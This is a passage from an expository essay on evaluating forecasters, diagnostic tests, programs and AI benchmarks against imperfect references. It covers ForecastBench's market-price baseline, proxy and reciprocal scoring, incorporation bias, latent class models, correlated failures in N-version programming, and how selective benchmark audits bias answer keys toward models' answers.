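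The constant also affects how large a lead looks. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converted the superforecasters' 80.3 and the best AI system's 75.8 back into Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50 percent larger than the superforecasters'. With August's constant, it would be about 33 percent larger, although the difference between the two adjusted scores would still be about 0.02.

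### Entrants against the market price

An adjusted score of zero on the tournament board means that a forecaster did exactly as well as the market price. In August 2026, Dominus tested which of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions did better or worse than that. To measure how much each entry's average depended on which questions it got, Dominus redrew its questions at random 2,000 times. Because 527 tests will produce some false findings by chance, Dominus applied a correction that limits their expected share of all findings to 5 percent. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market price and none were better.

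Without the correction, two entries beat the price: a system from the company Cassi AI (adjusted score −0.0220) and the superforecasters' median forecast (−0.0173). Dominus considers it fair to test these two separately because others had named them before the analysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, whose reputation comes from earlier tournaments, than for Cassi, which attracted attention because of its rank on this same leaderboard.

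The lack of a clear winner doesn't show that nobody can beat the market. The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 resolved questions, and half of all the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, which leaves little room for improvement.

The count of 442 also rests on a harsher standard than it seems to. The tournament board measures difficulty by the price on the deadline, but the organisers supply a price that is ten days older. On 3,175 questions, the deadline price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the supplied price 0.0843. A forecaster who copied the supplied price would trail the deadline price by about 0.008 and, with enough questions, would count as significantly worse. When Dominus used the supplied price as the standard, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, or 75 percent, did no better than copying it.

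ForecastBench runs some of its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. The typical index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50 percent, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so these models made their forecasts less accurate by changing it.

Researchers at Vaticinus Research, who develop forecasting systems themselves, tested whether models' forecasts contain information that the price lacks. They predicted outcomes from the price alone, then added a model's forecast and measured how much the prediction improved. Across 25 rounds, the average improvement was about 0.001 on a logarithmic scale where zero means no new information, and newer models did no better than older ones. Adding the superforecasters' forecasts improved the prediction by about 0.09, but that figure comes from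 23 people in a single round. Outside entries that do their own research seemed to add slightly more than the standard models, though the researchers consider this result fragile.

Subtracting the market's full error also favours entrants who happened to get questions on which the market scored badly. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. The adjustment very slightly disadvantaged the superforecasters, whose adjusted score would improve from −0.0173 to −0.0179 after correcting for their mix of questions.

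### The dispute over parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It also announced that Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

The statistical test measured how surprising the observed difference would be if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a test on limited data can miss a real difference in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially and that its comparison with forecasts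 from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Dominus's result is compatible with this claim. An AI system can match the superforecasters while neither has a clear lead over the market.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had compared improving AI systems with a two-year-old human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI. The objection is still correct, and the institute lists the same problem among its caveats.

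Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. This is only partly right. Karger and colleagues report that the 39 participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through the nine-day exercise. But each question got only about eight forecasts on average, while Good Judgment says it normally uses at least 16 people and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives.

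Good Judgment's strongest objection is that nobody has established whether the current leaders forecast independently or copy the market price. Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying alone wouldn't explain Cassi's lead over the market price, but it could explain most of a high score.

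Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market prices. It says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions, and gives the example of a rate cut in September 2025, to which superforecasters assigned a probability of 100 percent and the market one in the low 90s. A 92 percent forecast would give the market a Brier score of 0.0064, so the superforecasters gained very little by being certain, and one such case provides almost no evidence of skill.

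Contests that collect new human forecasts avoid the problem of the old snapshot. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's contests, reports that professional forecasters led the bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although chance could explain their lead in one of those quarters. Those bots are older than the systems in the July 2026 claim, so their losses don't refute that claim.

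### Filling in missing forecasts

Tournaments that score forecasters for every day a question is open need a rule for the days before a person's first forecast. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes how researchers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined people and machines, filled those days with the median score of the forecasters in the same experimental group.

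Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and the median score is 0.60 for the first 80 because most people expect an event that doesn't happen. A forecaster who joins on day 81 and scores 0.10 from then on averages 0.50 once the earlier days are filled with the median. If the group had been right, with a median of 0.05, the same forecaster would average 0.06. In both cases, most of the average comes from other people's forecasts.

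Good Judgment Open gets the same result with a different method, described in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. It subtracts the crowd's median score from the forecaster's, then multiplies the difference by the share of days on which the forecaster was active. A skipped question counts as zero, the same as matching the median. Forecasters therefore gain nothing by choosing easy questions, though they can still benefit from choosing ones where they expect to beat the crowd.

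Median filling also makes forecasters' scores more alike. If someone answers a third of the questions and beats the median by 0.06 on those, filling the rest with the median reduces their average lead to 0.02. With as many gaps as the Good Judgment Project had, this would hide much of the difference between good and average forecasters.

ForecastBench's organisers originally filled gaps with the crowd's forecast because they didn't want entrants to gain an advantage by collecting prices from the platforms' websites. The newer rule fills gaps with 50 percent, so entrants no longer get credit for the crowd's accuracy on questions they skip, but it distorts scores in a different way. A 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25, while the market averages about 0.077, so a gap usually worsens an entrant's score on that question by about 0.17 relative to the market. But if the market gave 90 percent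 to an event that didn't happen, the adjusted score for the gap is 0.25 − 0.81, or −0.56, and the entrant appears to have beaten the market easily without answering. Entrants must answer at least 95 percent of the questions, which limits both effects.

### Scoring forecasts before the outcome, or without one

*Proxy scoring* replaces the outcome in the scoring formula with an estimate of the event's probability, often the crowd's forecast. ForecastBench's provisional scores use this method. It can be more reliable than it sounds, because a single outcome depends heavily on luck. If an event has a true probability of 70 percent, there is a 30 percent chance that it won't happen and that a forecaster who said 50 percent will score better than one who correctly said 70.

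| Scored against | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome, if the event happens | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| The outcome, if it doesn't happen | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| A crowd forecast of 70% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| A crowd forecast of 50% | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Forecaster A is better than forecaster B but loses to B 30 percent of the time when they are scored against the outcome. When they are scored against the crowd's forecast, A always wins if the crowd is accurate and always loses if the crowd shares B's error.

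Over many questions, the average proxy score has three parts. If "error" means the distance of a forecast from the true probability, with a plus or minus sign, then

proxy score = forecaster's squared error + crowd's squared error − 2 × average product of their errors

The crowd's squared error is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The last term lowers the score of anyone whose errors resemble the crowd's, and lower scores are better. If the crowd's errors are unrelated to the forecasters', that term averages zero and the ranking is correct even though the crowd is imperfect. Otherwise, closeness to the crowd is a misleading sign of skill, and adding questions doesn't fix this.

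In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared proxy scores with scores from real outcomes, using data from a large geopolitical tournament. Proxy scores were competitive when there were few questions. This makes sense because luck in the outcomes matters most with few questions, while adding questions doesn't remove an error shared with the crowd.

*Reciprocal scoring* goes further and tells forecasters that their reward depends on predicting other forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the teams expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on. But a forecaster with better information may have to hide it. Someone who believes a risk is 20 percent but expects the others to say 60 earns the most by saying 60.

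Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions with checkable outcomes. They randomly assigned participants to ordinary scoring, reciprocal scoring or a control group. The reciprocal group, which had to predict the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, was about as accurate as the ordinary group, and both were more accurate than the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that the reciprocal group was slightly less accurate than the ordinary group, by an amount that chance could explain, and that it spent as much time and consulted as many sources.

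This experiment shows that people will work hard to predict a skilled group, and that doing so can lead them to accurate answers. The superforecasters were a fixed target, so it doesn't test what happens when two groups predict each other. In the second study, two teams of experienced forecasters did predict each other's answers about how policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, so the teams' answers couldn't be checked against an outcome.

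In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend supplementing ordinary accuracy measures with reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and other topics that are hard to score objectively. The experiment with checkable outcomes supports this use only indirectly. Forecasters who regularly see outcomes can discover and correct a shared mistake, but on a question about the next century, forecasters may all keep making the same mistake, and reciprocal scoring would reward them for it.

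## Human experts scored against other experts

A diagnosis often can't be checked against an outcome the way a forecast can, because many patients never have the operation or biopsy that would show what was wrong with them. Medical researchers therefore judge a new test, or a doctor, against the conclusions of other tests and doctors. Psychologists and software engineers faced the same problem long before anyone used language models as judges.

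### When the test helps make the diagnosis

*Incorporation bias* arises when the result of the test being evaluated forms part of the reference diagnosis. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates it with a study of whether hand X-rays predict which broken fingers will need surgery. Surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so it helps determine the outcome it is supposed to predict. In the three police studies the paper reviews, a field sobriety test was both the test being evaluated and the reference for impairment.

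*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that when a test is scored against a doctor's judgment, the doctor has often used that test to reach the judgment. This bias makes the test look more accurate than it is.

Including a test in the reference diagnosis can also make a rival test look worse. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the reference diagnosis included a competing test, such as C-reactive protein.

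An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10 percent of newborns are infected, and an old and a new blood test each detect 70 percent of infections and correctly clear 90 percent of healthy babies. Doctors count a baby as infected if either the old test or a bacterial culture is positive. The culture detects half of the infections and gives no false positives, and all errors are independent.

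| | Infections detected | Healthy babies cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests, in truth | 70% | 90% |
| Old test, against the doctors' diagnosis | 91% | 100% |
| New test, against the doctors' diagnosis | 39% | 89% |

The scoring treats every baby the old test flags as infected, so it never counts the old test's false alarms as errors. When the new test correctly clears one of those uninfected babies, it appears to have missed an infection.

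### Two readers of one image

Hiding the test result from the doctors who make the reference diagnosis prevents incorporation bias, but the doctors and the test can still make the same errors if they rely on the same image.

Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI programs that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 studies the reference was a person's reading of the image the program had seen, and one study didn't report enough to tell. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no case where the program's output had influenced the person's reading. But both the program and the person will miss a lesion that doesn't show on an X-ray. In teeth from human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27 percent of the lesions that microscopy confirmed, while a CT scan revealed 89 percent.

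Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate what this could mean for a program that finds 90 percent of the lesions the readers found. Suppose the readers found 27 percent of all lesions, and the program flags the ones they missed only as often as it flags healthy teeth, which is 2 percent of the time. It then detects

0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.26

or about 26 percent of all lesions. A real program may do better or worse on the lesions that readers miss, and a study that uses only the readers' labels can't show which.

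In one study, commercial software detected 92.3 percent of lesions when the reference was a set of readings of the same X-rays. In another, the reference was CT scans read by two specialists who had not seen the X-ray results. Software from the same family detected 47.9 percent of lesions in that study, and clinicians detected 65.3 percent. The studies also differed in their patients and design, and the first covered only 60 teeth, so the different references may explain only part of the gap in the software's results.

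### A majority of specialists against an adjudicated reference

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested how much a majority vote misses. Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-step scale. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately, then discussed each one they disagreed on until all three accepted one grade, a procedure called *adjudication*.

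Adjudication found moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. The individual specialists had detected 74 to 82 percent of these cases, and their majority grade detected 88 percent. For 22 of the 25 cases it missed, the majority grade had been "no disease". Discussion raised the grade of 97 photographs and lowered it for 16, so most of the majority's errors were grades that were too low.

Voting helped about as much as one would expect from independent graders: the majority missed 12 percent of cases, compared with about 13 percent if the specialists had missed cases independently at their individual rates. But this comparison leaves out the most important errors. The adjudicated reference is stricter than the vote, but it comes from the same specialists looking at the same photographs. They discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed, so any photograph that all three got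 wrong in the same way kept its wrong grade.

Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, and their majority grade caught 84 percent of the cases. The majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade on 193 photographs. The most common reason, in 69 of them, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 39 involved marks that looked like disease but came from the camera, such as dust on the lens. The specialists had disagreed over such marks too. The same speck can appear in many photographs and cause the same mistake repeatedly.

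The choice of reference also affected how much the researchers' AI models seemed to have improved. The table shows the chance that a model rates a random photograph with moderate or worse disease above a random photograph without it.

| Model | Against the majority | Against the adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Older model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

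The majority grades put the models in the right order but understated the total improvement by about a quarter (0.034 instead of 0.044). The final model may have had a small advantage on the adjudicated grades, because the researchers chose its settings using other photographs that specialists had adjudicated in the same way.

### Dermatologists against biopsies

Dermatologists' skin cancer diagnoses can be checked against biopsies instead of other dermatologists' opinions. *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) used 804 images of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. An average of 21 dermatologists judged each image. Their majority verdict disagreed with the biopsy on 277 images, or 34 percent, including 141 melanomas that the majority took for moles.

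The researchers trained one neural network on the majority verdicts and another on the biopsy results. They then tested each network against both kinds of label.

| | Accuracy against the majority | Accuracy against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on majority verdicts | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Network trained on biopsy results | 64.5% | 73.8% |

A hospital that had only the dermatologists' verdicts would choose the wrong network, by a margin of more than ten points.

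The formula for a faulty answer key explains why one score rose and the other fell. A faulty key raises the score of a network that shares more than half of the key's errors and lowers the score of one that shares fewer. The majority was wrong on 35 percent of the 384 test images. To produce the scores in the table, the network trained on majority verdicts must have shared about two thirds of those errors, and the network trained on biopsies just over a third.

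Dermatologists do better than this in ordinary practice. Every lesion in the study had looked suspicious enough to biopsy, and junior doctors filled in 92 of the 144 questionnaires. An easier set of lesions would probably reduce the majority's error rate, and therefore how wrong the ranking could be.

### Latent class models that overstate accuracy

When no biopsy or similar check exists, medical statisticians often use latent class models, which usually assume that tests err independently. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) applied one to three hearing tests given to 666 subjects whose true hearing status was known from a reference examination. The table compares the model's estimates with the actual error rates, as listed in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008).

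| Hearing test | False alarms, estimated | False alarms, actual | Missed cases, estimated | Missed cases, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

All six estimates are too low. The model also estimated that 54 percent of people had impaired hearing, when the true share was 42 percent. It gave anyone with at least two positive tests at least a 78 percent chance of impairment, but 42 percent of the people with normal hearing also had at least two positive tests.

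Spencer explains why the errors tend to go in this direction. The model sorts people into two hidden groups, which the analyst then interprets as "ill" and "healthy". It chooses the groups that best account for the agreement among the tests, and these needn't match the people's true condition. Let α be a test's false-alarm rate according to the model, β its rate of missed cases, and *w* the share of truly healthy people who end up in the "ill" group. If a person's test results depend only on the group, then

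true false-alarm rate = (1 − w)α + w(1 − β)

A useful test is positive more often in the "ill" group, so 1 − β is larger than α. The true rate is therefore at least α, and it is higher whenever w is above zero. The same argument applies to missed cases.

The hearing data fit this explanation well. Solving the equation for each of the three tests gives a *w* of 36 to 38 percent. The matching calculation for missed cases puts 22 to 25 percent of the people with impaired hearing in the "healthy" group. Together, these two shares also reproduce the model's mistaken 54 percent.

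The model can make the same error with survey answers. Spencer cites a study by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau, who asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three wordings and checked the answers against university records. On one wording, 26 percent of graduates with a D or F didn't report it, but the model's estimate was 2 percent. People who forget or conceal a bad grade tend to do so however the question is phrased, and the model treated their consistent answers as correct.

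Spencer also describes a model of 411 burglary and car-theft trials in which both the judge's and the jury's verdicts were known. The estimated share of innocent defendants whom judges convict was zero, but the standard error was 40 percentage points. The model also did not allow for misleading evidence that convinces both the judge and the jury.

Models that allow for correlated errors can give better estimates. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) simulated 500 patients who each took five tests, with correlated errors in four of them. Ignoring the correlation biased the estimates, while allowing for it reduced precision only slightly, even when there was no correlation. The study therefore recommends allowing for it by default. The simulated data suited this approach, though, because the fifth test's errors were independent of the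 rest and the correlation had the form that the best model assumed. An analyst working with real patients doesn't know whether either condition holds. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues report in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* that standard checks of a model's fit have trouble detecting when its assumptions fail.

### Ability tests scored by consensus

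Psychologists who test emotional intelligence often have no answer key. In the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, for example, test takers see a photograph of a face and rate how strongly it expresses various emotions. *Consensus scoring* gives each answer credit in proportion to the share of a large reference sample that chose it. The test's publishers also offer a version that uses emotion researchers as the reference sample.

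The usual objection to consensus scoring is that it marks down anyone more perceptive than the sample. Suppose 70 percent of the sample take a forced smile in a photograph for real happiness, and 20 percent recognise it as forced. The perceptive answer earns 0.20 points and the mistaken one 0.70. A consensus-scored test therefore can't include questions that most people get wrong, which an ordinary test needs to tell good candidates from excellent ones.

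Defenders reply that social convention partly determines what an expression means, so the common reading is more than a guess at the answer. This argument is convincing for questions about how most people would take a remark, but less convincing for questions about what the person in the photograph felt, since that person might have been able to report it.

Medical schools use a similar method in *script concordance tests*, which assess reasoning under uncertainty. A question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, then adds a new fact. The candidate rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and the score for each answer is the number of doctors who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If 10 of 15 doctors choose +1, four choose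 +2 and one chooses 0, those answers earn 1, 0.4 and 0.1 points.

Partial credit makes sense if competent doctors can reasonably differ, but the scoring treats a panel member's mistake the same as a reasonable difference of opinion. If patient records showed that the new fact makes the diagnosis much more likely, a candidate who knew this and answered +2 would still lose 0.6 points.

In 2025 medical researchers gave script concordance tests to language models. The models did about as well as medical students but worse than experienced doctors, and they chose the ends of the scale too often by the panels' standard. The researchers plausibly interpreted this as overconfidence. But the doctors had an advantage, since people much like them had written the answer key. Checking the models' extreme answers against what happened to real patients would show how many were overconfident and how many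 were right.

### Programs tested against one another

For safety-critical software, engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the majority decide each output. Some have also proposed testing the versions against each other by running them on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever they agree, which avoids working out the right answers by hand. Both methods depend on the versions rarely failing on the same input.

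Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

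Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on only about 127 inputs.

One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. If the failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one input. Comparing the two programs would not have revealed a failure where their wrong outputs matched. Three other programs all failed on the same 71 inputs, so a vote on their complete outputs couldn't have been right on any of those.

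Several students made the same mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson point out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs could also fail on the same input because of different mistakes, since an unusual input can expose weaknesses in unrelated parts of the code.

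Critics argued that the students had worked too casually and that a stricter development process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that failures also weren't independent in a NASA project with 20 programs from four universities. They cited another experiment in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. The people who design the tests may well overlook the same cases as the programmers.

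The reference program was in effect a twenty-eighth version. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that all 28 could contain the same fault, though they consider it very unlikely. If they did, the true overlap would be even larger.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which produced 48 usable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Shape of Code counted at least 424 such inputs within each language alone. Several programs in every language therefore failed on nearly all of these inputs, so using different languages did little to prevent shared failures.

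Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 inputs for a single program to 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of more than a hundred.

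### When resembling others is a good sign

A person who often agrees with others may still be a good judge. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) compared how often each person's yes/no decisions matched everyone else's with that person's accuracy, checked against medical follow-up, biopsies or other outside answers.

| People | Decisions | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
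|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 political events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of the public | 1,000 questions about which of two cities is larger | 0.84 |

Accurate people resembled one another because they gave the same right answers, while inaccurate people made different mistakes. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify people who then did better than average on new cases. The method could therefore help a hospital that has no record of how often its doctors are right.

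Kurvers and colleagues derive the condition for this. Take two members of a group of *N* people, and let p̄ be the average accuracy of everyone else. If errors are independent, then

difference in agreement = difference in accuracy × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2p̄ − 1)

In a group of 101 experts with an average accuracy of 70 percent, an expert who is 10 percentage points more accurate than a colleague will agree with the others about 4 points more often. If the average accuracy is 50 percent, the two will agree with the others equally often, and below 50 percent the more accurate expert will agree with them less often.

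Even when a group's average accuracy is above 50 percent, agreement with the group can fail to predict accuracy if some members share errors. The five models in the earlier peer-ranking example were right 82 percent of the time on average, but the three that shared a misconception agreed with the group more than the two that were always right. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that such subgroups can have this effect, although they found no sign of them in their four datasets. In simulations where everyone's decisions were correlated to a similar degree, agreement usually still predicted accuracy, but less strongly.

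The relationship between agreement and accuracy also disappeared on cases where most people were wrong. Someone chosen for agreeing with others will be right more often overall but is no more likely than anyone else to solve those cases. Agreement can therefore help an organisation choose whom to consult, even where the majority's answers would make a poor answer key.

### Where the human cases differ

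In most of these cases, people who worked separately still made the same errors because they were looking at the same photograph or solving the same awkward geometry problem. Adding more people with the same information would not remove that cause. CT scans, biopsies and university records revealed the errors because they provided different information.

The harm to an evaluation depended on how difficult the material was and what the evaluator wanted to know. The retina specialists' majority was wrong so rarely that it still ranked the AI models correctly, while the dermatologists' majority reversed a ranking. Overlapping failures hardly affected the missile programs' accuracy, but they invalidated predictions of a combined system's reliability. Nobody can say how large the error is in emotional intelligence tests, because some questions may have no right answer apart from the consensus.

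## When every contestant disagrees with the answer key

When every contestant's answer to a question is marked wrong, either they share a blind spot or the answer key is wrong. The scores are the same in both cases, so someone has to work out the answer again to find out which it is.

Audits of published tests have found both faulty questions and real failures by the models. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked parts of fifteen older tests, many of which leading models had nearly mastered. On most of them, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from wrong answers in the key or badly written questions. For example, one question about cows mentioned ten stalls at the start and twenty at the end. Among the real failures, most of the models misread a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it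 got full of ink", taking "it" to mean the pen. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first one more than 85 percent of the time.

### How auditors find the wrong entries

Checking every entry in an answer key by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors often use strong models to narrow the search. Several models answer all the questions, a program grades their answers against the existing key, and people inspect the questions where the two disagree. They then correct the key, repair the question or remove it. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one model had missed. For four of the six benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physicists checked only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt.

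*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) used human annotators to check part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for errors. Where they could, the annotators traced questions to their original source to get an answer from outside the test. The paper concluded that the share of questions with errors was not negligible and that fixing them automatically was difficult.

The most heavily audited test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects. The research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using some independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers, supported about 50 percent and left the rest open to interpretation.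 Scale AI, one of the test's makers, later put the error rate at 18 percent.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole test and could confirm only 668 questions without changes. They revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. A revision could be to the question, the worked solution or the answer, so 1,143 isn't the number of wrong answers.

The table's counts for the mathematics and reading tests come from Vendrow and colleagues, and the rest come from the physics audit. "Faulty" includes unclear questions as well as wrong answers.

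| Test | Questions that people checked | Faulty, as a share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | Those that at least one model missed, out of 270 | 2 (1%) |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Those that at least one model missed, out of 300 | 27 (9%) |
| Three reading-comprehension tests | Those that at least one model missed, out of 750 | 209 (28%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | The 98 that GPT-5.6 Sol always missed, out of 202 | 86 (43%) |
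| CritPt, research-level physics | All 56 in the audit | 21 (38%) |
| CMT-Benchmark, physics of solids and liquids | All 50 | 30 (60%) |

Unclear questions were the main problem on GSM8K. Only one of its 27 faulty items was a sound question with a wrong answer. (Vendrow and colleagues also give a lower figure for GSM8K, 5 percent.)

SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark mentioned earlier, uses a set of tests as its answer key, and a repair counts as correct if it passes them. People screened the benchmark's tasks in 2024, but later audits still found defects. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

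### Mistakes in physicists' own solutions

Experts who write new questions for a test also make mistakes. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and turned the answers into numbers that a program could check. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several of them. When the physicists rechecked their own solutions, they found and corrected subtle errors. Astra's answer was right in every corrected case, and each correction added two percentage points to its score, which rose to 49 out of 50.

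No model solved the remaining problem, which asks for a differential equation that produces a given curve. Chandra and colleagues say its solution involves some play on the wording of the question. So even this unanimous failure isn't clear evidence of a shared weakness.

A match between a model and the key is stronger evidence of a correct answer here than on a multiple-choice test, because calculations with different errors rarely give the same long number. But some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems. If a tool's mistake got into a physicist's solution, a model that made the same mistake would match the key, and the match would not prompt anyone to recheck the solution.

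### What selective checking misses

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, its answer key is wrong on 30 of them, and the models in the audit all give the same answers. On 10 of those 30 items the models give the key's wrong answer, and on the other 20 they are right. They are also wrong on 90 items where the key is right. That makes 100 wrong answers in total, so their true accuracy is 90 percent.

The auditors re-examine all 110 items on which the models and the key disagree, and correct the 20 wrong entries they find. They never look at the 10 wrong entries that the models agree with. The table also includes an outside system that is equally accurate but shares none of the key's errors.

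| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries in the key | 30 (3%) | 10 (1%) |
| Wrong entries that the models agree with | 10 | 10 |
| Score of the models in the audit (900 truly right) | 890 | 910 |
| Score of the outside system (900 truly right) | 870 | 890 |

The key is much better after the audit, but the models' score has gone from one point too low to one point too high, and they still lead an equally accurate system by two points. The whole lead comes from the 10 shared errors, none of which the audit removed. The auditors would also report the key's original error rate as 2 percent when it was 3 percent.

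Checking only the questions where a model disagrees with the answer key moves the key towards the models' answers. It also misses ambiguous questions that every model reads the way the question's author did, so Vendrow and colleagues call their counts of flawed questions a lower bound.

The auditors' mistakes can move the key further in the same direction. Suppose they see the models' answers and wrongly accept them on 9 of the 90 items where the key was right. The key then has 19 wrong entries, all of which match the models' answers.

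This makes it hard to interpret a rise in scores after an audit. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, had two expert teams propose repairs, used models' answers as supporting evidence and let in-house experts decide. Eight models then scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the question or answer had been wrong. Correct repairs would raise the scores, but so would repairs that replaced the key's answer with the models' answer. Because experts made the final decisions, much of the gain is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the gain alone.

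On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the auditors removed 86 questions, all of which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in the runs used for the audit. Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent, and its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from a quarter of a percentage point to three points. With only 116 questions left, chance could explain the wider lead. But the selection favoured Sol, because a faulty question stayed in the test if Sol matched its wrong answer, even if Fable had answered it correctly and lost the mark.

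The audit's main conclusion, that the benchmarks greatly understated the models' ability, doesn't depend on this selection. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the physicists examined every question in the audit, regardless of Sol's answers. They didn't have CritPt's official answers, so they derived their own. Sol scored 82.6 percent against those answers on the 56 original, unrepaired questions. The published score on all 70 questions was 32.3 percent.

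### Keeping only the questions that models failed

Some test designers reject a question if current models can answer it. This keeps the test difficult, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of those questions correctly is marked wrong, and the question stays in the test.

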